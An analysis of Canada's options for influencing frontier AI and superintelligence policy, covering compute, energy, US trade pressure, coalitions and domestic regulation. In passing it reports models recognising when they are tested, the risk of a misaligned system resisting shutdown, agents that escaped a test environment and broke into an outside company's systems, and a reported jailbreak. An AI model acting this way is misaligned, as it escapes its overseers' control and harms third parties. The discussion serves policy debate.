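# Canada's Options for Influencing Frontier AI and Superintelligence

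## Canada's position in frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. American and Chinese companies now build them, and no Canadian company is among the leaders. Several of the people who invented the underlying methods did their work in Canada, and the federal government has funded AI since 2017. But firms and governments elsewhere decide how fast the models improve and with what safeguards, though the results would also affect Canadians. Canada can influence these decisions mostly indirectly, through its laws, public money, researchers and diplomacy.

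Several leading companies are openly trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or outperforms people across most real-world tasks. Superintelligence, which does not exist yet, would greatly exceed human ability in virtually all domains. A middle power is a state other than the United States or China that has significant economic or diplomatic weight. In AI, the term refers only to such states that host no frontier developer, including Canada and Germany.

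### Why some researchers and executives fear losing control

AI models now do part of the work of building their successors, so a better model speeds up development of the next one. Engineers call this recursive self-improvement. Dario Amodei, CEO of the US developer Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that it "is starting to happen across the industry, including at Anthropic". He warned that, if unchecked, it could outpace people's ability to understand and control the systems (Singh, *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*, 2026).

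Speed matters because alignment, the task of making a system's goals and behaviour match what people intend, is still unsolved. If a company fails to align a system that outperforms people in the real world, that system could cause harm and resist attempts to shut it off. People could shut down a weaker system, but Tessari L’Allié (2025) argues in *Preparing for the AI Crisis* that there is no guarantee governments or the developer could ever regain control of this one.

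Testing may not catch such a fault beforehand, because some models now recognise when they are in a test, and their good behaviour there may not carry over to ordinary use. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, considered this a routine part of working with advanced AI, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He also worried that pressure to race would lead companies to skip steps in their oversight, though he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a rival.

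### Researchers, electricity and a shortage of compute

Canada's strongest asset in AI is its researchers. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, and the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Richard Sutton all did groundbreaking work there, and Bengio has been among the most prominent scientists warning that AI could threaten humanity. Research is concentrated at three national institutes: Mila in Montreal, the Vector Institute in Toronto and Amii in Edmonton. The federal government funds 130 research chairs and plans to increase that number to nearly 200 under *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026). Canada has found it harder to retain what its researchers produce. According to the government, nearly 70 per cent of Canadian-led start-ups end up with headquarters outside the country.

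The same strategy places Canada among the few countries with "frontier" model companies, referring to Cohere, a Toronto firm that sells large language models to businesses and governments. The government singles out the secure handling of sensitive data as Cohere's distinguishing strength. This is a selling point for banks and hospitals, but it has little to do with leading the field in capability. Cohere is an asset because few countries have a firm that trains its own general-purpose models, but it does not give Ottawa a say over the systems that people like Coxon fear.

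Canada's largest gap is in compute, the specialised chips and data centres that train and run AI models. Foreign factories make nearly all the advanced chips, and Canadian researchers train their models on foreign cloud platforms. The Government of Canada cites an estimate that the country's commercial users will need 5.5 gigawatts of AI compute by 2030, and it expects the largest cloud companies to supply much of that. The domestic projects under negotiation in June 2026 would provide 0.85 gigawatts by 2030, with room to grow to 2.3 gigawatts.

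The federal budget of November 2026 followed with a plan to secure 500 megawatts for Canadian AI companies, one of several measures that the law firm Gowling WLG describes in *Investing In Intelligence* (2026). Evan Solomon, who became Canada's first AI minister in 2025, said in BetaKit's *Q&A* (2026) that large firms buy up the capacity in big projects and leave little for anyone else. He said Ottawa could buy compute and resell it to smaller companies, or back the financing of new capacity, but he had not yet chosen between the two.

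Canada's electricity supply is an advantage in AI, but little power is available for large projects today. More than 83 per cent of the supply comes from hydro, nuclear, wind and other low-emission sources, and the cold climate makes data centres cheaper to cool. The government wants to double the system by 2050. The November budget proposes another $52 billion (Canadian) for electrification, of which $38.5 billion is the estimated cost of extending tax credits, as Reevely reported in *The Liberals pledge $52B more to double Canada’s electricity capacity by 2050* (2026). Expansion on that schedule will serve Canadian industry well enough, but it does very little for anyone who expects AGI before 2030.

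### Federal policy from 2017 to AI for All

Canada's federal AI policy began with research, under the 2017 Pan-Canadian AI Strategy. The rules that followed were light: a 2019 directive on the government's own automated decisions, a 2022 bill that never passed, and a voluntary code for industry in 2023. Canada also signed the Bletchley Declaration, an intergovernmental statement on AI safety, in 2023. The 2024 budget committed $2.4 billion to AI, nearly all of it for compute and business adoption, with about $0.1 billion for displaced workers and a new Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI), the federal body for AI safety research and testing. Prime Minister Mark Carney launched the current strategy, AI for All, on 4 June 2026. Gowling WLG, citing the November budget, puts its initial cost at $2.7 billion, while *Canada’s AI strategy contains $2.3 billion in spending but few details* (Riehl,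 2026), published on the day of the launch, puts it at $2.3 billion.

AI for All is mainly a plan to get Canadians using AI. It aims to raise the share of businesses that use AI from 12 per cent to 60 per cent by 2034, help create up to 250,000 jobs by 2031, and add nearly $200 billion to GDP. The government also intends to build a public supercomputer by 2031. The large sums match those aims: $700 million to help smaller firms pay for compute, $500 million for regional AI adoption, and $500 million for a fund that can take stakes in AI companies. CAISI gets $50 million, about two per cent of the total.

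The strategy does not use the terms AGI or superintelligence. Its closest reference is a promise to work with frontier companies and foreign partners against cyber and national security threats from advanced AI. It reports that half of Canadians regard AI as a threat to humanity, but the government treats this as a matter of low trust and low AI literacy, which it wants to fix because they hold back adoption. The strategy does not separately consider whether this fear is justified.

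### The alarm of September 2026

That possibility became front-page news three months after the launch. On 8 September Coxon, who was 27, resigned from Anthropic after four months there, before any of his shares vested. In a post on X that drew more than 125 million views, he accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

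Four days later Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. He proposed that each frontier company give outside evaluators lasting access to its systems, comparable to an employee's. He also proposed that companies in democratic countries coordinate, followed by a wider global effort that would perhaps include a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. Anthropic immediately committed to giving outside evaluators this access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same, and Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, wrote that Amodei was right.

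AFP's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026) describes earlier calls to slow down from Anthropic in June and Altman in July. It also describes a petition in which more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help pace automated AI development. OpenAI had also disclosed that AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into an outside company's systems.

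Solomon first responded on 9 September, in Edmonton. He acknowledged "real concerns" but said such warnings were not new, and he pointed to privacy legislation, technical solutions and work with other countries, as Karadeglija reported in *AI minister says solutions exist after Anthropic researcher quits over safety fears* (2026). A week later, at a conference in Montreal, he was asked whether he believed that AI poses an existential risk, a danger to humanity's survival. "We take all the risks seriously," he replied, and then talked about what the government had already done, according to CityNews' *As the debate over AI’s safety rages on around the world* (2026). Saying yes would have been hard to reconcile with a strategy designed to increase business use of AI fivefold, while saying no would have contradicted Bengio, whose safety non-profit LawZero received a promise of federal money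 that same day.

### The AIGS Canada plan

*Preparing for the AI Crisis*, an October 2025 white paper from the non-profit AIGS Canada (Artificial Intelligence Governance & Safety Canada), had answered the question without hedging eleven months earlier. Written by the group's founder, Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, it contains the fullest list of options anyone has put before federal politicians. AIGS Canada is non-partisan and has advised the federal government since 2022.

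Tessari L’Allié argues that leading companies could build AGI in as little as one to three years, that Canada cannot protect its citizens from a system built abroad, and that a country that pauses its own development is at the mercy of those that continue. Tessari L’Allié therefore concludes that every responsible path requires a global deal, and that national governments have to drive it because only they have the legal and military means.

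He leaves the content of the deal open. States might regulate the companies on their soil or buy seats on the boards of foreign ones. They might pool their resources in a single international laboratory, a "CERN for AGI" modelled on the European physics centre. They might give every nation the newest models at the same time, so that nobody gains a decisive lead. Or the first developer to build AGI safely might use it to police all the others. These options differ greatly, and the last would give enormous power to one company's AI. He calls for urgent research to compare them.

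For Canada itself the paper is more specific. It asks the federal government to focus on four actions by the third quarter of 2026:

- Set up a permanent task force on AGI, with the Prime Minister in the chair and key ministers, opposition leaders and premiers involved, and reconsider the priority of any file that AGI is likely to upset.
- Start global talks on AGI and host a summit by early 2026, with a possible worldwide pause and the "CERN for AGI" on the agenda.
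- Build resilience at home through sovereign compute, more varied supply chains, stronger infrastructure, preparation for a fall in income tax revenue, labels on AI content and bans on unacceptable capabilities.
- Hold nationwide consultations on the main decisions about AGI, and use the findings in domestic and foreign policy.

The last of those deadlines expired three weeks after Coxon resigned. Ottawa has moved furthest on resilience, which also serves its industrial policy. AI for All pays for compute, and a bill now before Parliament would require labels on synthetic content. The closest Ottawa has come to pursuing global talks is Carney's call in September for an international "technology stability board". In the November budget, the government committed only to exploring the idea.

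Tessari L'Allié bases his hopes for diplomacy on the claim that Canada is an ideal "neutral broker". He reasons that it has a good reputation abroad, that it is unlikely to build AGI first, and that Carney has led institutions through financial crises. Canada's being unlikely to build AGI first is the strongest of these reasons, because a country outside the race can propose limits on it without seeming to protect its own lead.

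Canada's neutrality between Washington and Beijing is doubtful. AI for All commits Canada to selling its models abroad as trusted alternatives and to joining a coalition of "aligned democracies" that would pool research, compute and purchasing power. Germany's digital minister told the Montreal conference that his country's alliance with Canada was "very much" about avoiding dependence on the United States and China. These commitments make Canada a competitor with a small market share, and the white paper offers no evidence that either great power would accept it as a go-between. Carney's contacts might secure a meeting, but they would not solve the harder problem, which Tessari L'Allié himself raises, that a global pause would take more cooperation, verification and enforcement than the world has ever managed.

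### Objections to the premise

All of this assumes that extreme risk is real enough to plan for. US President Donald Trump called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, made a more careful objection on the Montreal panel with Solomon. He said that people who announce a 10 per cent chance of human extinction mislead the public by presenting a "gut vibe check" as a measurement.

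Gomez is right that any such percentage is a personal judgement, since there is no record of past superintelligences from which to count the failures. But the missing record doesn't support a low number either, and the AIGS paper does not use an extinction percentage. It argues that AGI may come soon, that a loss of control could be permanent, and that preparation takes time. The weak point is the claim about timing because, as Tessari L'Allié notes, nobody knows how many technical breakthroughs still stand between current systems and AGI, or whether the present rate of progress will last. A reader who thinks that many breakthroughs remain can accept the rest of his argument and still see no emergency in 2026.

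The other main objection is about motive. Amodei had asked the US government to loosen antitrust rules so that AI companies could cooperate on safety. Gomez called the request a red flag and accused a few Silicon Valley firms of trying to stop others from catching up. Roland Lescure, the French finance minister, made a similar argument that day, saying that the calls to slow down come from "those at the top of the class", who would stay in first place if everyone behind them slowed too.

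The objection is plausible as an account of who gains, because a speed limit that binds every company equally preserves the ranking on the day it takes effect. But who gains doesn't determine whether the danger is real, and the objection doesn't fit Coxon well, since he gave up his shares and left the industry. It also doesn't fit well with the one step Anthropic took alone, which opens its own systems to outsiders and requires nothing of its rivals. The objection is strongest against the coordination that Amodei wants next. If the leading companies wrote the terms of a slowdown among themselves under an antitrust exemption, countries such as Canada and France would have to trust those companies about both the danger and the remedy.

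Gomez also has an interest here, because his company, Cohere, trails the firms whose proposals he attacks. The federal government has an interest too, because it funds Bengio's organization and has since agreed to invest up to $1.6 billion in Cohere, on terms that Solomon declines to publish.

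## How a country without a leading AI company can gain influence

A country that builds no frontier models can still influence the companies and governments that do if it controls something they want. Its influence depends on who else could supply that thing, how long switching suppliers would take, and how badly the country would hurt itself by withholding it. It also depends on how much the country asks for. American companies are usually glad to sell their models abroad, so access is a modest request. Asking them to build the next model more slowly, or to prove first that it is safe, is a much larger one.

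### Energy, sites, minerals and researchers

Energy is Canada's largest source of leverage. Canada supplied 64 per cent of US crude oil imports by volume in 2025, up from 41 per cent in 2015, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Canada Trade Relations* (2026). Washington is careful not to disrupt this supply. When President Trump announced 50 per cent tariffs on Canadian goods from wine to cement in July 2026, he exempted energy, potash and critical minerals, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

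The United States could not quickly replace 1.4 billion barrels of Canadian oil a year, but Canada could not quickly find another buyer for it. The shortage would also affect American motorists long before it affected an AI company. Washington would have good reason to doubt that Ottawa would cut off exports over the safety of a language model.

Critical minerals are more directly tied to AI, because chips and power equipment need them. The Congressional Research Service counts Canada among the top suppliers of these minerals to the United States, and Canadian firms can receive US federal money under the Defense Production Act. New mines take years to open, so the United States would struggle to replace this supply at short notice, though it is discussing a minerals agreement with several countries to diversify its sources. However, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands could hold up AI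 development far more directly than a supplier of raw ore could, because the chip industry still depends on their factories and machines. Even they would probably lose that power within several years, as the superpowers built their own supply chains.

Canada also has room for data centres. It has 0.3 gigawatts of AI capacity today and plans for 3.5 to 4 gigawatts, according to BCG's *Data centres are the new critical infrastructure*. Developers have proposed far more, a total of 22.1 gigawatts, according to an August 2025 briefing note for AI minister Evan Solomon reported by CJME, a Saskatchewan radio station. If companies built all of it, Canada would rank second in the G7, behind the United States. A single Alberta proposal, Wonder Valley, accounts for more than 7 gigawatts, according to a map of Canadian data centres by The Logic, a business news site.

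Canada will have surplus compute to bargain with only if domestic demand stays below planned capacity, and forecasts of that demand differ. BCG expects Canadian workloads to need about 1.3 gigawatts by 2030, so more than 2 gigawatts of the planned capacity could serve foreign customers. If Canada instead needs the 5.5 gigawatts given in the Government of Canada's strategy, demand would exceed all the capacity now planned and Canada itself would be short of compute.

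Hosting a data centre is also a weak form of control. According to the briefing note, much of the proposed capacity would go to the largest US technology companies. Until those companies break ground, they can choose another country at little cost. A running site is harder to replace because building another would take a year or more, but the provinces make many of the decisions about its power. Quebec requires provincial approval for any project above 5 megawatts, and a Montreal think tank expects the province to be heading toward a power shortage by 2027, The Logic reported. In Alberta, the grid operator allocated 907 of its 1,200 available megawatts to one joint venture with an unnamed customer. Shortly before, The Logic had reported that Meta was close to a deal with the same developers.

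Canada has less power to withhold its AI researchers than any of its other assets, because they are free to take jobs in San Francisco. The United States and China have nearly 70 per cent of the world's top-tier AI researchers, according to Telecom Live's *Digital swing states*, and Canada shares the remainder with every other country. The Canadian government can pay researchers to work on safety, and their reputation makes other countries more willing to listen to Canada.

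### Access to the Canadian market

Governments can also set conditions for selling in their market. This works when leaving would cost a company more than complying, but Canada, with some 40 million people, is a small market for an American developer. Even a large group of countries might not have enough leverage. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues in *The Awareness Gap* that if much of the world slowed the spread of AI through regulation, the great powers' domestic markets might still sustain further progress, though they would attract less ambitious investment.

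Eric Miller, a trade consultant, is more hopeful about countries acting together. He told an Ottawa conference in October 2026 that Netflix earns more than half its revenue outside the United States, and that a few markets like Canada and the EU could hurt such a company by acting together (Karadeglija, *U.S. won't drop digital issues in trade talks*, 2026). But a streaming service already depends on its foreign subscribers, while an AI developer whose investors expect it to build superintelligence may tolerate years of lost foreign sales.

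Canada has tried using its market alone, with a digital services tax. The tax was set at 3 per cent of a company's digital revenue from Canadian users above $20 million a year, backdated to 2022. On 27 June 2025, three days before Ottawa was to collect the first payments, Trump broke off trade talks and called the tax a "blatant attack", according to Zawya's *Canada rescinds digital services tax in bid to advance trade talks* (2025). The government withdrew the tax two days later. The Department of Finance Canada's *Canada rescinds digital services tax to advance broader trade negotiations* (2025) presented the withdrawal as support for a trade deal by 21 July 2025. There was still no deal by December 2026.

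### Exposure to American retaliation

Canada sends 72 per cent of its goods exports to the United States, so Washington can punish almost any Canadian policy it dislikes. Trade talks broke down again in August 2026, and 50 per cent US tariffs took effect the next day, even on goods that qualify as duty-free under the USMCA, the North American trade agreement. Canada responded on 8 September with tariffs on $27.6 billion of American goods, and the United States then banned some Canadian imports. Trump has said that tariffs on Canadian cars, trucks, auto parts and steel will rise to 50 per cent on 1 January 2027 unless the two countries reach a deal, according to The Rio Times' *US-Canada Tariff Talks Face a 50% Deadline* (2026).

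The pressure goes beyond tariffs. The Congressional Research Service (2026) noted in September that Washington had also demanded financial concessions before it would let a new bridge between Michigan and Ontario open, and had reportedly threatened to annul a 1908 boundary treaty.

Digital policy is already part of the dispute. Steve Verheul, formerly Canada's chief trade negotiator, told the October conference that sovereign cloud services and control over data are where "the real battleground" with the United States will be. He pointed out that it is hard to write a digital rule that Washington will not call discriminatory, because so many of the largest companies are American. This problem would be extreme for a Canadian law on frontier developers, since nearly every company it covered would be American and the rest would be Chinese. The US Trade Representative's list of grievances also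 includes the federal preference for Canadian suppliers in public purchasing, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Key U.S. complaints against Canada ahead of trade review* (2026).

This exposure is a serious constraint, but the record does not show that concessions prevent tariffs. Canada still faced them after it dropped the digital services tax and retreated from making streaming companies pay for Canadian content. It now bears heavy penalties even though it has not passed any rules on frontier AI. The argument for caution is that Canada still has a lot to lose, especially in the car industry.

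### Ideas and convening

Drafting rules and hosting talks takes few resources and is less likely to provoke retaliation. Canada's main asset here is the standing of people like Yoshua Bengio, who oversees the International AI Safety Report, a yearly survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts. Canada also held the G7 presidency in 2025.

The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* explains how a weak country might gain influence by supplying neutral wording for limits on AI. Rivals distrust any limit that the other side proposes, but both could adopt a third country's wording without seeming to concede. The method relies on restraints that benefit each adopter regardless of what its rivals do, such as protecting models against theft. It works worst for a slowdown, the restraint that people worried about superintelligence most want,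 because a company that slows alone falls behind.

Some countries gain influence by refusing to choose a side. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) describes how South Korea, Singapore and India do this by delaying commitments, aligning with a great power only on some issues, and translating between competing sets of rules. Canada has less room for this because, as Wasif (2026) argued in *Canada's AI Future in a Whirlwind of Change*, it supports the UN's work on AI while negotiating economic integration with the United States, which is defunding the UN.

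Convening talks is the contribution other countries can most easily replace. France chaired the G7 in 2026, Britain has its own AI security institute, and Singapore can host a meeting as well as Canada can. To gain influence this way, Canada would have to offer a better draft text than the others, or act before they do.

### The Davos speech and the case for joining with others

Carney's *Davos 2026* (2026), his address to the World Economic Forum that January, is the fullest statement of why Canada should work with other countries. He said that great powers now use trade, finance and supply chains as weapons, and that countries like Canada should stop pretending the old rules still protect them. He compared this pretence to the Czech dissident Václav Havel's example of a greengrocer who avoids trouble by displaying a communist slogan he does not believe, and said Canada was taking its own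 sign down.

His practical argument is that a middle power bargaining alone with a hegemon has to accept what it is offered, and competes with similar countries to be the most accommodating. If those countries act together, they can share the cost of becoming less dependent. He wanted different coalitions for different problems rather than one fixed bloc. On AI, he described cooperation among like-minded democracies so that they would not have to choose between "hegemons and hyper-scalers" (the superpowers and the largest cloud companies). The speech does not mention AI safety or loss of control.

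Canada has done more to build partnerships in trade than in AI. By January 2026 it had signed 12 trade and security deals in six months and joined a European defence procurement scheme. It was also promoting a link between the EU and the Trans-Pacific Partnership that would cover 1.5 billion people. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, has since suggested that Canada become the EU's first associate member. But Europe's market gives it influence even without Canada, and Canada stands to gain far more from the partnership than it contributes.

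### June 2026: the access restriction and the Evian summit

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Kahn, 2026). The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. The US government was concerned about a reported jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Anthropic complied by switching both models off worldwide. A month earlier, Leicht had predicted in his newsletter, *Threading the Needle*, that access to frontier AI would soon be "scarce and selective".

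Carney responded two days later in Ireland. He said nobody had done anything wrong, but Canada would be wrong to accept its dependence without building alternatives. "It is never a good idea to have one option," he said (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*).

The G7 leaders met that week in Evian, France, and on 17 June they had a closed-door lunch with about a dozen technology executives. At the lunch, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis called for a US-led coalition to shape international AI rules. Amodei wanted it to cover access to frontier models, a chip trade that excluded China, and the risks of cyberattack and bioterrorism. Anonymous sources told CNBC that Carney agreed the United States could lead, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*.

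OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed an international forum for testing standards and impartial analysis of risks. Carney compared it to the Financial Stability Board, which governments set up after the 2008 crisis (Hemmadi, *G7 leaders and tech CEOs look for common front on AI standards*, 2026). The same day, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, made a competing offer, calling for an AI cooperation organization open to all countries (Quartz, 2026).

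The lunch produced no binding commitments. The summit's leaders did agree to share data, impartial evaluations and common methods for assessing models, and reports of a US-led "trusted partner" programme soon followed (Bitter, 2026, *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*). Emmanuel Macron, the host, said he expected progress on wider access to American models within weeks.

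Carney's two positions that week are compatible, because alternatives to American AI will take years to build and until then a Canadian prime minister has to work with the United States. But allies' endorsement is one of the few things Washington might have wanted from that lunch, and if the reports are right, Carney gave his without getting anything specific in return.

The US Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026). The department settled the matter with an American company, and nothing suggests that Canada's objections sped up the settlement.

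The next restriction could last longer. Anthropic had to cut off its American customers too, which gave both sides a reason to settle quickly. A company that could cut off foreign customers alone would be under less pressure to settle. Washington also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, as Sobhan reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026).

In June, a government used powers it already had to take two leading models off the market within hours, which is some evidence that firmer control of frontier AI is possible. Canada has no such power over an American company, so its best chance of stopping a dangerous model may be to persuade Washington to act.

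### Allying with a superpower

One response to this dependence is to accept it, side with the likely winner and hope for good treatment. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* calls this the "Vassal's Wager". The paper assumes that once AI does most AI research, the country with the best system also improves fastest, so its lead keeps growing and it could eventually overpower every other country. A middle power makes the wager because it cannot win this race or stop it alone.

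The wager succeeds only if the patron builds superintelligence first, keeps control of it, and avoids a devastating war with a rival that believes it is losing. If a government gave each of these a 70 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones had gone well, the chance of all three would be about one in three. Even if all three happened, the ally would have no recourse if the patron chose to override its sovereignty.

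Canada's experience since 2025 is a reason to take that last point seriously. Canada is one of the oldest American allies, yet the United States has imposed tariffs on it, called it a future 51st state and cut off its access to AI models. It did this even though the two countries still need each other, and a patron with superintelligence would need Canada much less.

An alliance with a leading AI power can benefit the junior partner. Chatham House gives the example of the United Arab Emirates, which gave up on full technological independence and became the first foreign partner in Stargate, the American data-centre programme, in return for privileged access to advanced models. The Emirates had capital and energy to offer and negotiated the terms in advance. Canada also has capital and energy, but it depends on the American market for most of its exports.

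The wager also looks less desperate if AI progress stalls. According to the paper, if AI levels off before it can automate AI research, no single factor will decide the outcome, and the future will be harder to predict. Canada could then depend on American AI as it depends on American aircraft, at a high but tolerable cost.

### Bargaining over what the United States needs

Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, proposes that middle powers support the United States only in return for continued access to frontier AI. The United States needs allies because nobody knows whether it or China will build superintelligence first. Middle powers should host secure data centres for American companies in return for guaranteed access, use AI widely and buy large stakes in AI developers, so that cutting them off would hurt American interests. They also need a credible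 alternative to the United States, which can only be China. In the extreme case, countries that make chips or chipmaking equipment would threaten to sell to China instead.

If the allies fall behind anyway, the plan's second stage is for them to use their remaining leverage to demand that American superintelligence be built to refuse any order to crush other countries. Forethought admits that this is a lot to ask. The promise would bind only if the United States could not retrain the system, switch it off or replace it, which would permanently hand military power to an AI. That should alarm anyone who worries about losing control of AI. Under the proposal, allies could also make a milder demand now, for transparency about how the US government's AI systems are meant to behave.

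Forethought's plan is aimed at the UK, Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Canada is not on the list, and it lacks the chip industry that the threat depends on. It could still follow parts of the plan, because its pension funds are among the world's largest investors, and developers want to build data centres there. Neither advantage would have helped in June, because the order applied to users by nationality, regardless of where the servers were or who held shares.

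Canada has also tried a mild version of moving closer to China, with discouraging results. It signed a strategic partnership with Beijing in January 2026 and cut tariffs on some Chinese goods. When the United States declined to renew the USMCA in July, its trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the White House was concerned that China could use Canada as a back door into the American market, according to Global News' *U.S. flags concerns over Canada's ties to China* (2026). Canada got Washington's attention, which leverage requires, but Washington responded with pressure, and Canada had no chip exports to push back with.

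### A bloc of middle powers

Carney's Davos argument suggests that countries should pool their resources to gain what each lacks alone. A bloc that included the EU, Japan, South Korea and Canada would have a huge market, energy, minerals and much of the chip supply chain. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* recommends that countries share the capabilities that need scale, support this with binding agreements to buy from one another, and concentrate on regulated fields such as health care, transport and infrastructure. Liu's *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (2026) favours small groups of trusted countries with complementary strengths. Both proposals would make members less dependent, but neither would by itself slow a frontier developer.

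On 16 June, the day before the Evian lunch, AI policy specialists met at the British High Commission in Ottawa to discuss the International AI Safety Report. Several wanted middle powers, perhaps led by Canada, to create an authority over AI companies. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* quotes participants without naming them. One adviser said that "nothing would happen" if Carney called for a pause in AI development, because Canada lacked the chips to bargain with, and argued that this was the reason to build a coalition. The adviser also complained that little had followed from the Davos speech.

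Any such bloc would be hard to hold together. The United States can offer one member better access or lower tariffs for staying out, and each has reason to accept before the others do. Carney blamed the collapse of the August trade talks on last-minute American demands that would have limited Canada's deals with other countries, though Greer says Canada walked away from a nearly finished agreement. If Carney is right, the United States is already using trade talks to discourage the coalitions he described at Davos. G7 members are also funding their own national and European programmes. A shared frontier model, the project that would bind them most closely, might cost around US$500 billion.

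### Leicht's critique

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* (January 2026), Leicht argues that all attempts to steer American developers from abroad have become unrealistic. He writes that people who work on AI safety in middle powers keep looking for ways to use their governments to influence the United States, through domestic laws, treaties or threats, and that they should instead help their own countries cope with AI.

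His main example is the EU's AI Act. He grants that its code of practice for general-purpose models is well designed, but he expects developers to ask the US government to fight any rule as soon as it becomes burdensome. He is more critical of international proposals such as "red lines" at the United Nations, because the UN has no power over a major state that refuses to comply.

Leicht also explains that outside regulation once worked because officials could put demanding rules into force while few politicians were watching, and companies had adjusted before anyone organized opposition to the rules. The EU's data protection law succeeded this way. AI is now too prominent for that, and the US government watches for foreign rules on its technology companies. He adds that trying to regulate from outside does harm, because American opponents can dismiss safety rules as a European import, and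 because governments stop listening to advocates who ask them to use scarce leverage on a global cause.

He wants these advocates to work on deployment, meaning how AI enters a country's economy and public services. Without such work, he told 80,000 Hours, most countries will get all of the risk from AI and very few of the benefits. Middle powers need defences against criminals and terrorists who use AI, and a plan for when wages that once went to their workers flow to American AI companies they cannot tax. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) says the race middle powers could win is the one to adapt frontier AI to their governments and economies.

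Ottawa already follows part of this advice, since AI for All spends nearly all its money on adoption and compute, but it has focused less on the defences. Adoption also carries a risk, which became clear in June. A country that runs its hospitals and banks on American models has more to lose when Washington restricts them. Forethought hopes that heavy use will make companies reluctant to cut a customer off. It may, but the US government made the decision in June.

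### Replies to Leicht

The blogger guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, replies that middle powers already have leverage and could pool it to negotiate for access. This would cost far less than building their own frontier model, and they would lose little if the coalition fell apart. The proposal is sensible, but it concerns access and does not rebut Leicht's claim that outsiders cannot change how the models are built.

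Leicht assumes that developers will enlist Washington against foreign rules, but some of their own staff may want other countries to act. At the Ottawa meeting, one advocate back from a trip to California said that people working on frontier models were very worried about the pace and wanted middle powers to step in, because they did not regard the US government as a reliable partner. If many of a developer's engineers would welcome foreign rules, the company might oppose those rules less strongly, although staff do not decide its lobbying.

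Since January, Amodei and Altman have both asked for international standards (at Evian) and offered outside evaluators deep access to their systems (in September). A foreign government is in a better position when it asks a company to keep a promise than when it imposes a new duty. But Amodei's proposed coalition would be led by the United States, which fits Leicht's view that influence now has to go through Washington. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) argues that middle powers cannot write binding treaties for frontier developers on their own, but can build the machinery that treaties would need.

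The disagreement depends on which danger matters most. Good policy on deployment can reduce fraud, cyberattacks and unemployment, but it would do almost nothing against a superintelligence that escaped its developer's control in another country. That danger led AIGS Canada to conclude that only a global deal would be enough. Leicht allows that middle powers might later influence how frontier AI is built if they first become strong by pursuing their own interests. That would take many years, and AIGS Canada warns that there may not be that much time before AGI.

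## Domestic law and public investment as levers abroad

Canada can pass a law or buy shares in a company without another government's consent, so these are its quickest levers. Their effect on frontier developers is indirect and depends on whether those companies find it easier to comply with Canadian demands than to avoid them.

### How a national rule changes conduct abroad

A country can require developers to meet a condition before selling in its market, such as testing each model for dangerous abilities, and penalize those that don't. A foreign developer can then comply worldwide, adapt its product or paperwork for that one country, or leave. The law changes what the developer does in other countries only if it complies worldwide, and a developer that stays will adapt locally whenever that is cheaper than changing what it does for everyone.

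A national rule can spread a safety test to other countries much more easily than it can spread a slowdown. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer makes $200 million a year in Canada. If Ottawa required a safety test costing $10 million, the company would run it, and users in other countries would benefit too because the company sells the same model everywhere. If Ottawa instead required a three-month wait before each release, waiting everywhere might cost the company billions, so it would delay the release only in Canada.

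The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, spread abroad because companies had to rebuild how they collected, stored and processed data, and then had no economic reason to run a weaker system elsewhere. Christoph (2026), as summarised by Schwab and colleagues, doubts that AI rules will spread the same way. A developer can sell the same model in every market and vary only the documents, giving European customers a full risk assessment and everyone else the legal minimum. This adds little cost because the main expense is building the model.

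Iradukunda (2025) argues that companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI end up following it everywhere, because its safety measures apply to the model itself and customising a model for each market is costly.

The reply is convincing for some duties. If a law makes a company train its model to refuse help with bioweapons, the company could avoid making the same change elsewhere only by maintaining a second, more dangerous model. But if a law requires a report, the company can file it with the EU and send Canada nothing. Changing a model usually costs more than meeting other duties, and a small market like Canada's gives a company little reason to pay for it. A Canadian duty of this sort would have its best chance of working if the EU already imposed the same one.

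### What twenty middle powers have put into law

Few governments have tried to bind developers. For their August 2026 study, Schwab and colleagues searched the laws, guidance, strategies and draft bills of 19 middle powers and the EU. They worked from the original texts and sorted each provision into four areas: assessing large-scale risks, testing models, prohibiting certain uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. When a full search found nothing, they recorded that as a finding. Outside experts checked the findings for each jurisdiction.

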